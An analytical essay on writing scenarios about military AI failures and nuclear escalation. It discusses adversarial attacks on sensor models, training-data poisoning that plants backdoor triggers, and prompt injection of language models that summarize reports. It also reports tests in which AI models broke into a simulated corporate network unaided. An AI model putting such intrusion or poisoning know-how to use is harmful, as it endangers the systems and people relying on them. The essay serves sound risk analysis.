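The radar test took place entirely on a computer. The researchers added simulated metal reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. The model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, so Red would draw attention to what it wanted to hide.

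For intercepted signals, the researchers tested speaker-recognition software on Mandarin recordings of 100 people. It identified 82 per cent of clips correctly. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56 per cent with added static, and 32 per cent with a slight loss of recording quality. This supports the report's argument that crude methods often work better, but the comparison favours crude methods because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software. The researchers also noted that newer attacks on speaker recognition had worked when played through the air in quiet rooms, and thought that attacks on audio could be approaching practical use.

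Combining sensors should make Red's task harder, since a printed pattern does not fool a radar. The researchers argued for this but did not test it, drawing instead on an accident. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with laser, radar and camera sensors killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. According to the researchers, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object even when its classification changes.

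Three kinds of sensor are not enough for Blue to rule out the suspected-poisoning case. They help if their errors are independent, but an attacker who corrupts the data after the system merges it does not have to fool any of the sensors.

### Why the researchers were not more worried

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. To design such an attack, Red needs information that is hard to get, or has to build its own training data and model. Red also cannot control the distance or angle from which Blue looks, and it often has cheaper ways to hide things. Once Blue discovers an attack, it can retrain its model on examples of it, so the attack may work only once.

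The argument about retraining depends on time. The researchers compare the problem to radar and countermeasures in the Second World War, when the side that first noticed and replaced a defeated device had the advantage. They estimate that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a response and weeks to train personnel, although it could install new software within hours. They also concede that hidden objects are hard to notice. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended within days, so an attack that works only until the other side responds could still work for a whole crisis.

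A larger limitation for strategists is that the researchers left decoys and false alarms for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Many scenarios about strategic stability depend on a false alarm, including Blue's false-launch case. The findings about hiding don't show whether an attack could cause one. An attacker might need to fool Blue only once, at the right moment, to cause a false alarm, while Red has to fool Blue almost every time Blue looks to stay hidden.

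False alarms are more likely than missed objects to reach a person who can catch the error. In RAND's vignette, humans review the objects the AI reports but not the ones it misses. Zhang and colleagues expected decoys mainly to waste analysts' time until Blue was forced to ignore the AI. That may be right for a search lasting weeks, but in the false-launch case the reviewers have only minutes. The scenario's writer therefore needs separate evidence on how early-warning systems and their operators handle false signals.

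### Poisoning, language models and intrusion

In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) takes nearly the opposite view to RAND's. She argues that attacks on AI are easy to carry out, often take less expertise and money than building the systems did, and may be within reach of non-state groups. Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access. In her example, an attacker modifies drone imagery data to disguise a mobile missile launcher, whereas RAND's researchers excluded direct changes to the data. Painting a pattern that fools a distant camera can be impractical even if changing the picture afterwards is easy. But her comparison with the cost of building the system is the wrong one, because what matters to an attacker is the cost of getting in and the cost of the alternatives.

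Later work increasingly treats access as the main question. Smith and Ingram of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker can get into the network. The mathematical attacks usually rely on gradients, which are calculations of how small changes to an input would change the model's output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that real attackers had used gradients to evade intrusion detection. That paper is about software that guards computer networks, and secret operations against military sensors might leave no public evidence. Still, a scenario writer who needs an attack on Blue's system should consider a network break-in before an input designed to fool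 the model.

The National Academies likewise consider cyberspace the most likely route of access. They doubt that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are practical against the Air Force's normal protections. But they add that an attacker may develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one, as RAND's image test also suggests.

Poisoning fits the running example better than anything RAND tested. Attackers can create a backdoor by inserting examples into the training data. The system then behaves normally until a particular feature in its input triggers an error. According to the National Academies, nobody can test a system for every possible trigger. This makes the crisis in the scenario more believable, since Blue's technicians could run tests all night, find nothing wrong and still be unable to tell their leaders that the system is safe.

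An attacker can also get in through the supply chain. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A developer who downloaded one could give an intruder access to the computer as well as the model.

Language models can be attacked in a way that RAND's study of images, radar and voices did not cover. They receive instructions and information in the same ordinary language, so an attacker may be able to manipulate one through the text it reads. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could leak data through the documents the assistant consulted. The risk grows when the model can run code or query databases. If Blue's decision-support software summarizes reports with a language model, an enemy may be able to influence the summaries without tampering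 with a sensor. This makes Blue's case of the harmless-looking moves easier to defend as technically possible than it would have been in 2022.

### The falling cost of breaking in

The strongest evidence that intrusion has become easier comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute, a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

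*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to complete the test. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The AI Security Institute and its partners had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. The institute reported in April that the best model at the time had completed an easier test, on a small and weakly defended network, in only three of ten attempts.

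The test leaves out much of what an attacker would face in Blue's case. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A military network may also have no connection to the internet. The $168 was the cost of computing. After breaking in, the attacker still has to find the right data, understand them well enough to change them believably, and stay unnoticed for months. Because nobody was watching the test network, the test provides no evidence about whether an attacker could stay unnoticed.

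The safeguards may not be an obstacle for long. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones, at a fraction of the cost. Developers cannot reliably enforce safeguards on these downloadable models. If the same gap applies to Zero Energy, an attacker could download a model of this strength by the spring of 2027.

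In November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

In the running example, the writer should split the cost entry in two. Breaking in may now take few resources, while altering the data undetected probably still takes specialists and months of preparation. Easier break-ins would make a third party a more credible suspect than it was in 2022, particularly one that only wants Blue to find signs of tampering.

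The threat model should also state its date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimates of how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, models can complete reliably. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. The length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second. A writer who decided a year ago that an intrusion was too difficult should check again, and a scenario set in 2030 should state how it assumes defences will also improve.

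### How much detail to publish

A published scenario should specify what the attacker achieves and what the defender sees, and leave out how the attacker does it. For the running example, this is enough:

- **What the attacker achieves:** Blue's system overlooks some of Red's missile trucks and reports its results with the usual confidence.
- **What Blue sees:** During the crisis, technicians find training records whose origin they cannot trace. They don't know who added them, how many there are or which trucks they affect.

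Blue's leaders would face the same choice whether the false records came from a bribed contractor or a stolen password. Similarly, a strategist can use Saltini's example of a disguised launcher without knowing how anyone would modify the imagery. Describing the method of attack would add little to the analysis and might help a real attacker. It would also make the scenario outdated sooner, since developers may fix that particular flaw while other ways to produce the same effect remain.

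A scenario should include the technical facts that would affect leaders' decisions, such as whether the intruder is still in the system, how long a repair would take, and whether the backup was trained on the same data. To test whether the attack method matters, the writer can replace it with another that has the same effects. If nobody in the scenario would act differently, the writer can leave the method out.

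Withholding the details of an attack prevents readers from checking whether it would work. The writer can have specialists in AI, computer security and the relevant sensors review the full threat model in private, then publish the reviewers' specialties, the date of the review, any disagreements and the public evidence they relied on. The writer should also state which conditions would make the attack impossible. An example would be that Blue never retrains its system on data from Red's territory and no intruder can reach its training records. Readers who know that a real system meets those conditions can then reject the scenario for that system without learning how to attack another.

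## Tracing the path from a failed AI system to a decision to escalate

A scenario can describe a technically possible attack without explaining why a government would escalate. A writer could have Blue's analysts show that someone corrupted the tracking system's training data, then have Blue attack Red for no clear reason. To explain the escalation, the writer can divide the story into seven links: the starting condition, the attack, the system's error, what each side sees, what each side believes, the choice one side makes, and the other side's response. Each link needs a reason it follows from the one before and a point at which the chain could break.

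### The links in a real case

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case that includes most of these links, although nobody attacked the AI system. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military.

| Link | The Chinese ship |
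|---|---|
| Starting condition | The United States is at war with Iran |
| Attack | None |
| System error | A chatbot misidentifies the ship's cargo |
| What people see | An intelligence report |
| What they believe | The ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Choice | The military plans to intercept the ship |
| Response | None, because the US military stops before boarding |

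According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report had "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to fight over the ship, the fighting would have had to spread, and one side would have had to use nuclear weapons.

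Accounts differ on what broke the chain of events, which is the detail a scenario writer would most like to know. According to The Jerusalem Post, an analyst at Special Operations Command found out that AI had generated the report, while Biddle describes the analyst as the person who used a language model to produce it. The military was lucky if the report's author happened to admit using AI, but if someone else caught the error in a routine check, a writer could include that check in a scenario as a safeguard.

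An error affects a decision only if people believe it, so the writer also has to explain why they do. Investigators found one explanation after the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link that ships and aircraft use to share information had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and two returning jets had been tagged as "unknown". The investigators pointed to an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. AI played no part in this, but the operators of Blue's tracking system could make the same kind of mistake. They might take an empty stretch of road as proof that no missile truck is there, because they assume the system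 would have shown one.

The two governments may also have different information about the failure. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes AI errors that people can identify, AI errors they cannot, and natural distortion of a signal. It also separates disruption from destruction, and intentional acts from accidental or unauthorized ones. Several of these can look the same from outside. If a satellite stops sending data, its owner may suspect a solar storm, a software fault or enemy action. The scenario's writer should therefore note which causes each side can rule out, and when.

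Writers often use time pressure to connect what leaders believe to what they choose to do. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, argues that AI speeds up military operations and leaves people less time to deliberate. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines commanders who have only minutes to answer a warning and may depend entirely on the AI's judgement. However, a short deadline only explains why leaders fail to check a report. They could still do nothing, so the writer also needs to give them a reason to use force, such as a fear of losing their missiles.

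A human decision-maker will not necessarily stop the chain from system failure to escalation. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. They think these systems have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that a human remains in charge. A scenario writer who has a person stop the chain should specify what that person knows apart from the system's output.

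In some real cases that looked dangerous, the last step, a military response, never came. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) notes that in March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, by accident according to India, and people feared that Pakistan would respond in kind. Later that year, a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, and people feared that NATO might be drawn into war. Neither fear came true. A scenario writer who has Red respond to an ambiguous event with force should explain what Red knows or fears that Pakistan and NATO did not.

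### Three pathways from AI failure to escalation

In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim describe three ways a failed AI system can lead to a decision to escalate, and match each to a kind of escalation.

| Pathway | What happens | Kind of escalation |
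|---|---|---|
| Interference | An operation that uses AI, or interferes with an enemy's AI, causes failures that nobody foresaw and that spread to other systems | Accidental |
| Bad information | An AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or used for the wrong problem misleads decision-makers | Inadvertent |
| Discovery | Leaders learn that someone has compromised an AI system and doubt that their critical capabilities will work or survive | Deliberate |

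All three pathways could start from the same tampering with Blue's tracking system. On the interference pathway, Red meant only to hide its trucks, but if Blue's air-defence software also uses the tracking data, the tampering could make that software mistake a Red transport aircraft for a threat and fire on it. On the bad-information pathway, the system could report that Red's trucks are heading for launch sites when they are on a routine drill. Blue might then move its own forces without realizing that Red will see this as preparation for war. On the discovery pathway, the technicians' report is enough to change what Blue's leaders do, even if the system makes no further mistakes.

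According to Hoffman and Kim, discovering the tampering drives leaders towards deliberate escalation if conflict already appears imminent. In peacetime, Blue could take the system offline and retrain it. During the border crisis, however, Blue's leaders may fear that the tampering is the start of an attack, or that they will soon lose their ability to find Red's missiles and must use it while they can.

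Bad information can lead to deliberate as well as inadvertent escalation. A government that acts on a false report still escalates deliberately if it knows it is striking first. A scenario writer can show which kind of escalation is happening by stating what the decision-makers think they are doing when they give the order.

Hoffman and Kim see a dilemma behind all three pathways. Leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but then become uncertain whether the AI works. The brief's remedies give a scenario writer possible points at which to interrupt a pathway. Militaries could require confidence measures and safeguards that detect a compromise. They could use AI for narrow questions and have people interpret an enemy's intent. Senior leaders could help test the systems they will rely on, and governments could refrain from operations against AI systems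 when the risk of escalation is high.

One of these remedies, a safeguard that detects a compromise, protects leaders from bad information but can also start a chain, because the discovery pathway begins with detection. If Blue's technicians had never checked the training records, Blue's leaders would have gone on trusting a faulty picture, perhaps calmly. That does not make detection a mistake, since the faulty picture could have misled them in other ways. But Blue needs to decide in advance what its leaders will do if the safeguard detects a compromise, and a scenario that includes the safeguard should describe that plan or state that Blue has none.

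### Tests for an invented future

A scenario can give a reason for every step and still be far-fetched. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, sets out tests for judging such scenarios. He borrows the idea of "future counterfactuals" from the political scientist Steven Weber. The writer picks a moment, inserts an event that has not happened, and reasons forward from there. The logic is the same whether that moment is in 1962 or 2030, because everything after the inserted event is imaginary.

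Unlike a historian, someone writing about 2030 has no record to work from and could invent almost anything. Johnson says writers can limit themselves by relying on tested theories or criteria, staying within current science, and using mostly conditions that already exist or should exist soon.

His tests come from a set that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published in 1996 for counterfactuals about world politics. Adapted to scenarios, they amount to six questions:

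| Test | Question for the writer |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Which condition changes, and what outcome is supposed to follow? |
| Logical consistency | Why does each step follow, and what else would the change affect? |
| Fit with known facts | How little does the story have to invent? |
| Fit with theory and statistics | Do established theories and past frequencies support the steps? |
| Projectability | If the reasoning is right, what else should people be able to observe? |
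| Proximity | Is the chain short enough that other events are unlikely to divert it? |

Johnson's example for the third test is the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Someone who claims that the First World War would not have happened without it changes only one small fact. The second test is harder to pass, because nobody can change one thing in world politics and hold everything else constant. Johnson therefore asks the writer only to identify the main forces behind a decision and say what else would probably change if they did. He doesn't assign probabilities to his own scenarios, because wars between nuclear powers provide no frequencies from which to estimate them.

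Each uncertain step between an AI failure and a decision to escalate makes the whole scenario less likely, even if every step seems reasonable on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before. A three-step chain then reaches its end about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a seven-step chain about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

### A false-flag attack on warning satellites

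In one of Johnson's three scenarios, a third party starts a war between two nuclear powers. Strategists call this a catalytic war. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) had already applied the idea to AI. A false-flag attack is one that the attacker disguises as someone else's.

The scenario opens early in a conflict in the South China Sea, when a terrorist group, a state's proxy or a criminal gang launches a cyber operation against the early-warning satellites of the United States and China. Each country denies responsibility and thinks the other attacked as a prelude to a first strike. Washington fears its missiles are vulnerable without full warning and raises its nuclear alert. To signal resolve, it also sends malware into China's conventional command network. The malware accidentally disables part of China's nuclear command system,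 and Beijing assumes this was deliberate. Fearing that it will lose control of its nuclear forces, Beijing delegates "pre-launch authority" to AI decision-support systems. Then, under pressure at home and without proof of who attacked the satellites, it launches a limited nuclear strike on American bases in Guam.

The outcome is clear enough to pass the first test. The starting event is less clear, since the attacker could be almost anyone and the method could be manipulated data, spoofing, a flood of bots or some other deception. Johnson assumes the attack is technically feasible, but that depends on the method, since a flood of bots on social media would not disable a satellite. He argues that the operation would need less expertise than building nuclear weapons but, as with Saltini's comparison, that does not show whether a criminal gang could break into the satellites of two superpowers.

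The story's most serious problem is logical consistency. Each government knows that it did not attack the other's satellites. Once both have issued denials, each has presumably heard the other's accusation, and so has reason to think that somebody else attacked its rival. Washington could suspect Beijing of faking the damage to Chinese satellites, but the story includes no such suspicion. Without a suspicion of this kind, both sides have reason to look for a third party, and the escalation would most naturally stop at this point.

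The malware is also hard to explain. Johnson describes it as a de-escalatory measure, yet it is an attack on an enemy's command network while both sides are tense. His diagram of the same chain omits the malware and shows the attack on the satellites as enough to make Beijing fear a strike on its leadership. The text and the diagram therefore give different reasons for the same nuclear strike, which suggests that only the scenario's ending is fixed.

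Theory supports the early steps toward escalation better than the late ones. Johnson assumes an intense security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look threatening to the other. This explains why both would suspect the worst, but not why Beijing would choose to strike Guam. A limited strike there would invite the attack Beijing fears without destroying the American submarines and land-based missiles that could carry it out.

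The scenario also relies on delegation to AI, which has become harder to defend since China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. A government could break that promise in a war, but the writer would have to explain why. The delegation is unnecessary anyway, because China's leaders make the decision to strike.

The story does poorly on proximity because seven things have to happen after the attack on the satellites: mutual blame, a higher American alert, the malware, its accidental spread, Beijing's misreading of it, the delegation of authority and the strike. The projectability test is more useful because it suggests a way to test one link of the chain on real events. If losing its warning satellites makes a government raise its alert and blame its rival, past satellite failures at tense moments should have had some of the same effect. A researcher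 could look for such cases in the archives.

### The 2030 flash war

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, uses a faster-moving scenario to challenge a theory Glenn Snyder proposed in 1961. Snyder argued that if two states can destroy each other, all-out war between them becomes less likely but smaller conflicts become more likely. In the dominant interpretation, which Johnson calls the red-line model, the fear of nuclear war also keeps those smaller conflicts from growing. Johnson prefers the brinkmanship model, in which every such conflict carries an unavoidable risk of nuclear war.

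In the story, the United States rushes a decision-support system called SPRS into service before it has finished testing it. China, afraid of falling behind, introduces a similar system called SIAS. Tension over Taiwan is high, and the island's president has just received a delegation from Washington. Then events move quickly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese uncrewed vessel on a spying mission and sinks it |
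| 06:50 | After a wave of bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations, events pass Beijing's threshold for action |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions hit American and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese nuclear missile trucks appear to be moving |
| 07:20 | SPRS rates this as a major threat and recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House authorizes a flight by an autonomous strategic bomber |
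| 07:35 | SIAS reports increased communication between American commands |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises its assessment of the threat of an American pre-emptive strike |
| 07:45 | SIAS advises a limited conventional strike on American forces in the Pacific |
| 07:50 | China's military leaders authorize the strike |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the coming attack and recommends a limited nuclear response |

A limited nuclear exchange follows and kills millions of people. Afterwards, the designers cannot fully explain why the two systems gave the advice they did.

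In Johnson's story, only 35 minutes pass between the first American recommendation and the nuclear one. He lists four assumptions behind it. A reader can find out which ones the outcome depends on by using the same test as Dewar's planners, reversing each assumption and checking whether the ending changes.

| Stated assumption | If it were false |
|---|---|
| Rivalry in the region and tension over Taiwan grow | The collision would probably remain a local incident |
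| The United States and China are in an intense security dilemma | Beijing might see the bomber flight as a warning and not as the start of an attack |
| China's nuclear forces modernize and expand, and Washington accepts that each side is vulnerable to the other | Beijing would have more reason to fear losing its missiles, so war would be easier to explain |
| Both countries put AI-powered strategic decision-making into their nuclear command networks | The same misreadings could happen, but over hours or days, with more chances to correct them |

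The third assumption makes the ending less plausible. At 07:50 China's leaders fear a disarming strike, but a larger and more modern nuclear force is harder to disarm. Johnson partly intends this, since he wants to show that a nuclear stalemate may fail to keep the peace. But he still needs to explain why leaders with a fairly secure second-strike capability would act as though they had none. The only reasons he gives are their anxiety and their growing reliance on SIAS.

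Johnson's scenario also depends on three assumptions that Johnson does not list, and these matter more than the listed ones. The first is that both systems recommend force when the picture is unclear. The second is that leaders on both sides approve that advice within five minutes, although human players in wargames have tended to discount advice from AI. The third is that nobody telephones the other capital during the 85 minutes. If any of these assumptions were false, the escalation could stop at 07:25 or 07:50. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares such a war to high-speed trading, where stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt the market when prices move too fast. An agreed pause between a system's advice and a leader's order would work in the same way, if each side trusted the other to keep to it.

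The story also has a gap at its most important step. SPRS recommends a nuclear response, and a nuclear exchange follows. Johnson says that leaders in both capitals authorized it but never explains why the American leaders agreed. The red-line model predicts that leaders will hold back at this point. Because Johnson wrote the story to challenge that model, this is the decision he most needs to explain. It is also odd that SPRS recommends a nuclear response at all, since the story introduces it as a tool for logistics, cyber operations, space and energy management.

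The two systems fail differently. SIAS appears to be wrong that Washington was planning a pre-emptive strike, since nothing in the story suggests it was. SPRS's last warning is correct, because China's leaders had authorized their attack five minutes earlier. Making SPRS more accurate would not have helped at that point, because the damage came from its recommendation. Adding an intruder who tampers with SIAS at 07:35 would turn the flash war into an attack scenario, but the rest of the chain, including its weak links, would stay the same.

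Johnson presents the war as an example of unintentional nuclear use. Yet the leaders in his story order every strike themselves, and he notes that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. Under SIPRI's definitions, these strikes are deliberate escalation by people who have been misled or hurried.

### The circularity objection

A more basic objection is that neither story can test a theory, because its author chose both the premises and the ending. If Johnson had believed the red-line model, he could have written that the White House ignored SPRS at 07:55, and the same scenario would have supported the opposite conclusion.

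The 2022 article is open to this objection. In it, Johnson hypothesizes that nuclear rivals are more likely to use force in ways that could lead to nuclear war when they have new technologies such as AI than when they don't. He ends each scenario by arguing that the chain of events would have been impossible or much less likely without these technologies, and he counts this as support for the hypothesis. But he built each chain around the technologies, so it was bound to break without them.

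Even a perfectly believable chain would not establish the hypothesis, because the hypothesis compares total risks and a scenario traces only one route to war. In a hypothetical case, 3 in every 1,000 crises between two rivals end in nuclear war without AI. AI opens a new route to war that adds 1 in 1,000, but it also gives clearer warning, which prevents 2 of the original 3. The total falls to 2 in 1,000 despite the new route. Such a benefit is plausible. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation could make operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis.

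Johnson writes in the 2024 article that the scenarios are meant to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions behind the red-line model, and he lists unfalsifiable hypotheses among the method's weaknesses. In the 2022 article, he says that a counterfactual should be judged by whether it changes how people see a problem, not by whether it predicts the future.

This reply justifies the word "illustrate" but not "test". If someone claimed that a limited conflict between nuclear powers *cannot* become nuclear, one story in which every step is possible would refute it. But in the red-line model, as Johnson describes it, the risk is negligible rather than zero. That is a claim about frequency, which no single story can refute, however believable. The 2024 article nevertheless concludes that it "finds support" for the brinkmanship model. It would be more accurate to say that the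 story shows some of the red-line model's assumptions, such as that leaders have time to think and know what the other side is doing.

An author who has read the literature on AI and war may also find an escalatory ending natural and never notice that it needs an argument. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most of this emerging literature concentrates on risks and ethics, and that several accounts predict flash wars. Horowitz points out that different assumptions about accidents, types of government and technological progress could change conclusions about how AI affects stability. He also expects psychology and organizations to matter more than the technology.

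Writers can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by writing two endings from the same premises and saying exactly what separates them. They can also ask someone who disagrees with them to write one of the endings, or let players make the decisions. In a note to another of his 2022 scenarios, in which Russian proxies spread false reports about Chinese missiles, Johnson mentions that software might expose the lie or that one government might reassure the other privately. He doesn't write those versions, which would have shown readers how much would have to change to prevent the war.

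### Two endings for Blue and Red

Blue's analysts can build both endings into the running example from the start. The early links are the same in each:

| Link | What happens | Reason | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | Blue and Red are in a border crisis, and Blue relies on AI to follow Red's missile trucks | People cannot process all the sensor data themselves | Blue keeps a smaller team tracking some trucks by hand |
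| Attack | Months earlier, someone added false records to the training data | Red wants to protect its second strike, or a third party wants Blue to distrust its data | Blue checks where records come from before it uses them |
| System error | The system overlooks some trucks and reports its usual confidence | It has learned from the false records | A separate sensor keeps showing trucks that the system misses |
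| What each side sees | Blue's technicians find records they cannot trace, while Red sees nothing new | The crisis prompts Blue to check its systems | The technicians trace the records within hours |

The two branches differ only in Blue's backup copy of the system. In the first, the only backup was trained on the same suspect records. In the second, Blue has kept an older copy made before anyone added those records.

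| Link | No clean copy | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| What Blue believes | An unknown number of trucks are missing from the picture, and Red may be preparing to attack | Four trucks were missing, and the older copy shows roughly where they are |
| Blue's choice | It sends armed aircraft along the border to look for the trucks | It switches to the older copy and keeps its aircraft back |
| What Red sees | Armed aircraft are searching the areas where it hides its missiles | Nothing new |
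| What Red believes | Blue is preparing to destroy its missiles | The dispute is still about the border |
| Red's response | It scatters the trucks and orders their crews to be ready to launch | It leaves the trucks on their usual routine |

In the branch without a clean copy, Blue moves weapons because of the tracking picture before anyone has traced the suspect data. The analysts said in advance that this would count against Blue's policy. The chain starts on CSET's discovery pathway, which the brief associates with deliberate escalation. Here the escalation is inadvertent, because Blue's leaders think they are only gathering information and do not foresee how their aircraft will look to Red.

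It makes sense for Red to scatter its trucks, whoever corrupted the data. If Red did it, it can infer from the aircraft that Blue has found out and may soon be able to see the trucks again. If a third party did it, Red has no idea why Blue is suddenly searching for its missiles. The attacker's identity matters more if Blue calls Red to try to stop the escalation. If Red is innocent, it would have to believe that Blue had been tracking its missiles, had lost some of them because of bad data, and was flying armed aircraft along the border just to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a similar worry, that a country would find it exceedingly hard to calm a crisis after an accident with its military AI that looked like aggression. Blue may also decide not to call because it does not want Red to know that it has lost sight of some of the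 trucks.

The calm branch depends on what the older system finds, as well as on the clean copy. That system finds only four missing trucks, none of them moving towards a launch site. If it had found forty, Blue's leaders might have been more frightened than before they checked. The analysts should therefore record the number as an assumption and try others. They may find that above a certain number, the clean copy is no longer enough to keep the aircraft on the ground.

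Blue's choice is the weakest link in the escalatory branch. Its leaders could wait, search with unarmed satellites, or keep their aircraft far enough from the border that Red would not feel threatened. The analysts reject these options because satellites pass too seldom and leaders who fear an attack will not want to wait for the next pass. A reader who accepts every earlier link can still doubt this reasoning, and the analysts cannot settle the matter by adding more detail to the story.

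## Playing the scenario with human decision-makers

Blue's analysts could not settle by argument whether leaders who had lost confidence in their tracking picture would send armed aircraft to the border. They can give other people the same facts and see what they do. This partly answers the circularity objection, because the scenario's author no longer decides how everyone responds. The author still chooses the crisis, the information and usually the enemy's moves, so a badly designed game can push players towards one ending almost as firmly as a story does.

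Games also supply evidence that is hard to get otherwise. Jean-François Bélanger, who ran an EU-funded project on nuclear wargames, explains in CORDIS's *Could war-gaming help turn back the hands of the doomsday clock?* (2026) that he simulated leaders' decisions because leaders mostly decide in private and leave little data. Panda and Reddie, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), consider players' reasons important as well as their decisions, particularly in a game that people play only once or twice. They therefore consider the discussion afterwards, when players explain their thinking, essential to the analysis.

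### Design choices

Designers want a game to be realistic, absorbing and easy to analyse, but improving it in one of these respects tends to make it worse in another. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) call this the "wargamer's trilemma" in *Wargames as Data*. For example, making players choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops would make a game more realistic, but the players would soon lose interest.

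Using real countries gives a scenario real geography and history, but players may act out what they already believe about Washington or Beijing and pay less attention to the problem in the game. Fictional countries reduce this tendency but don't remove it. In SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame that some of the same researchers built, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

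A fixed menu of actions makes it easy to compare teams, but it can suggest options that players would never have thought of. Open answers show what players come up with by themselves, but researchers then have to sort the answers into categories. A game with more options needs more teams before any pattern becomes statistically clear. The choice of players limits how complicated the rules can be. Reddie and colleagues note that hobbyists may enjoy complicated rules that would put policymakers off.

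A single run of a game shows what one group did on one day, so to find out what caused a decision, researchers have to repeat the game, change one thing, and randomly assign players to the different versions. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, recommends such controlled games for studying AI in nuclear command, for example by comparing players with and without AI decision support. Such games are still rare. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames it reviewed lacked adequate statistics or enough comparison groups. It attributes the small numbers of runs to limited resources.

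### The 2023 exercise on AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a tabletop exercise on AI in NC3 for the US State Department. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, describe it. Their project brought together senior American officials and AI researchers, many of them specialists in AI safety. The players advised a national leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries, and the role of AI grew from round to round:

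| Round | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adopting AI in the nuclear command system |
| 1.5 | A rival matches the AI or tries to outdo it |
| 2 | Merging data into one stream |
| 3 | Decision-support software that runs on the merged stream |
| 3.5 | Attacks on the decision-support software |
| 4 | Adding AI targeting to it |

Players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machines. Some argued that decision-makers have learned how far to trust intelligence from human sources but not how far to trust an algorithm's output. Others replied that people probably overrate human sources as well.

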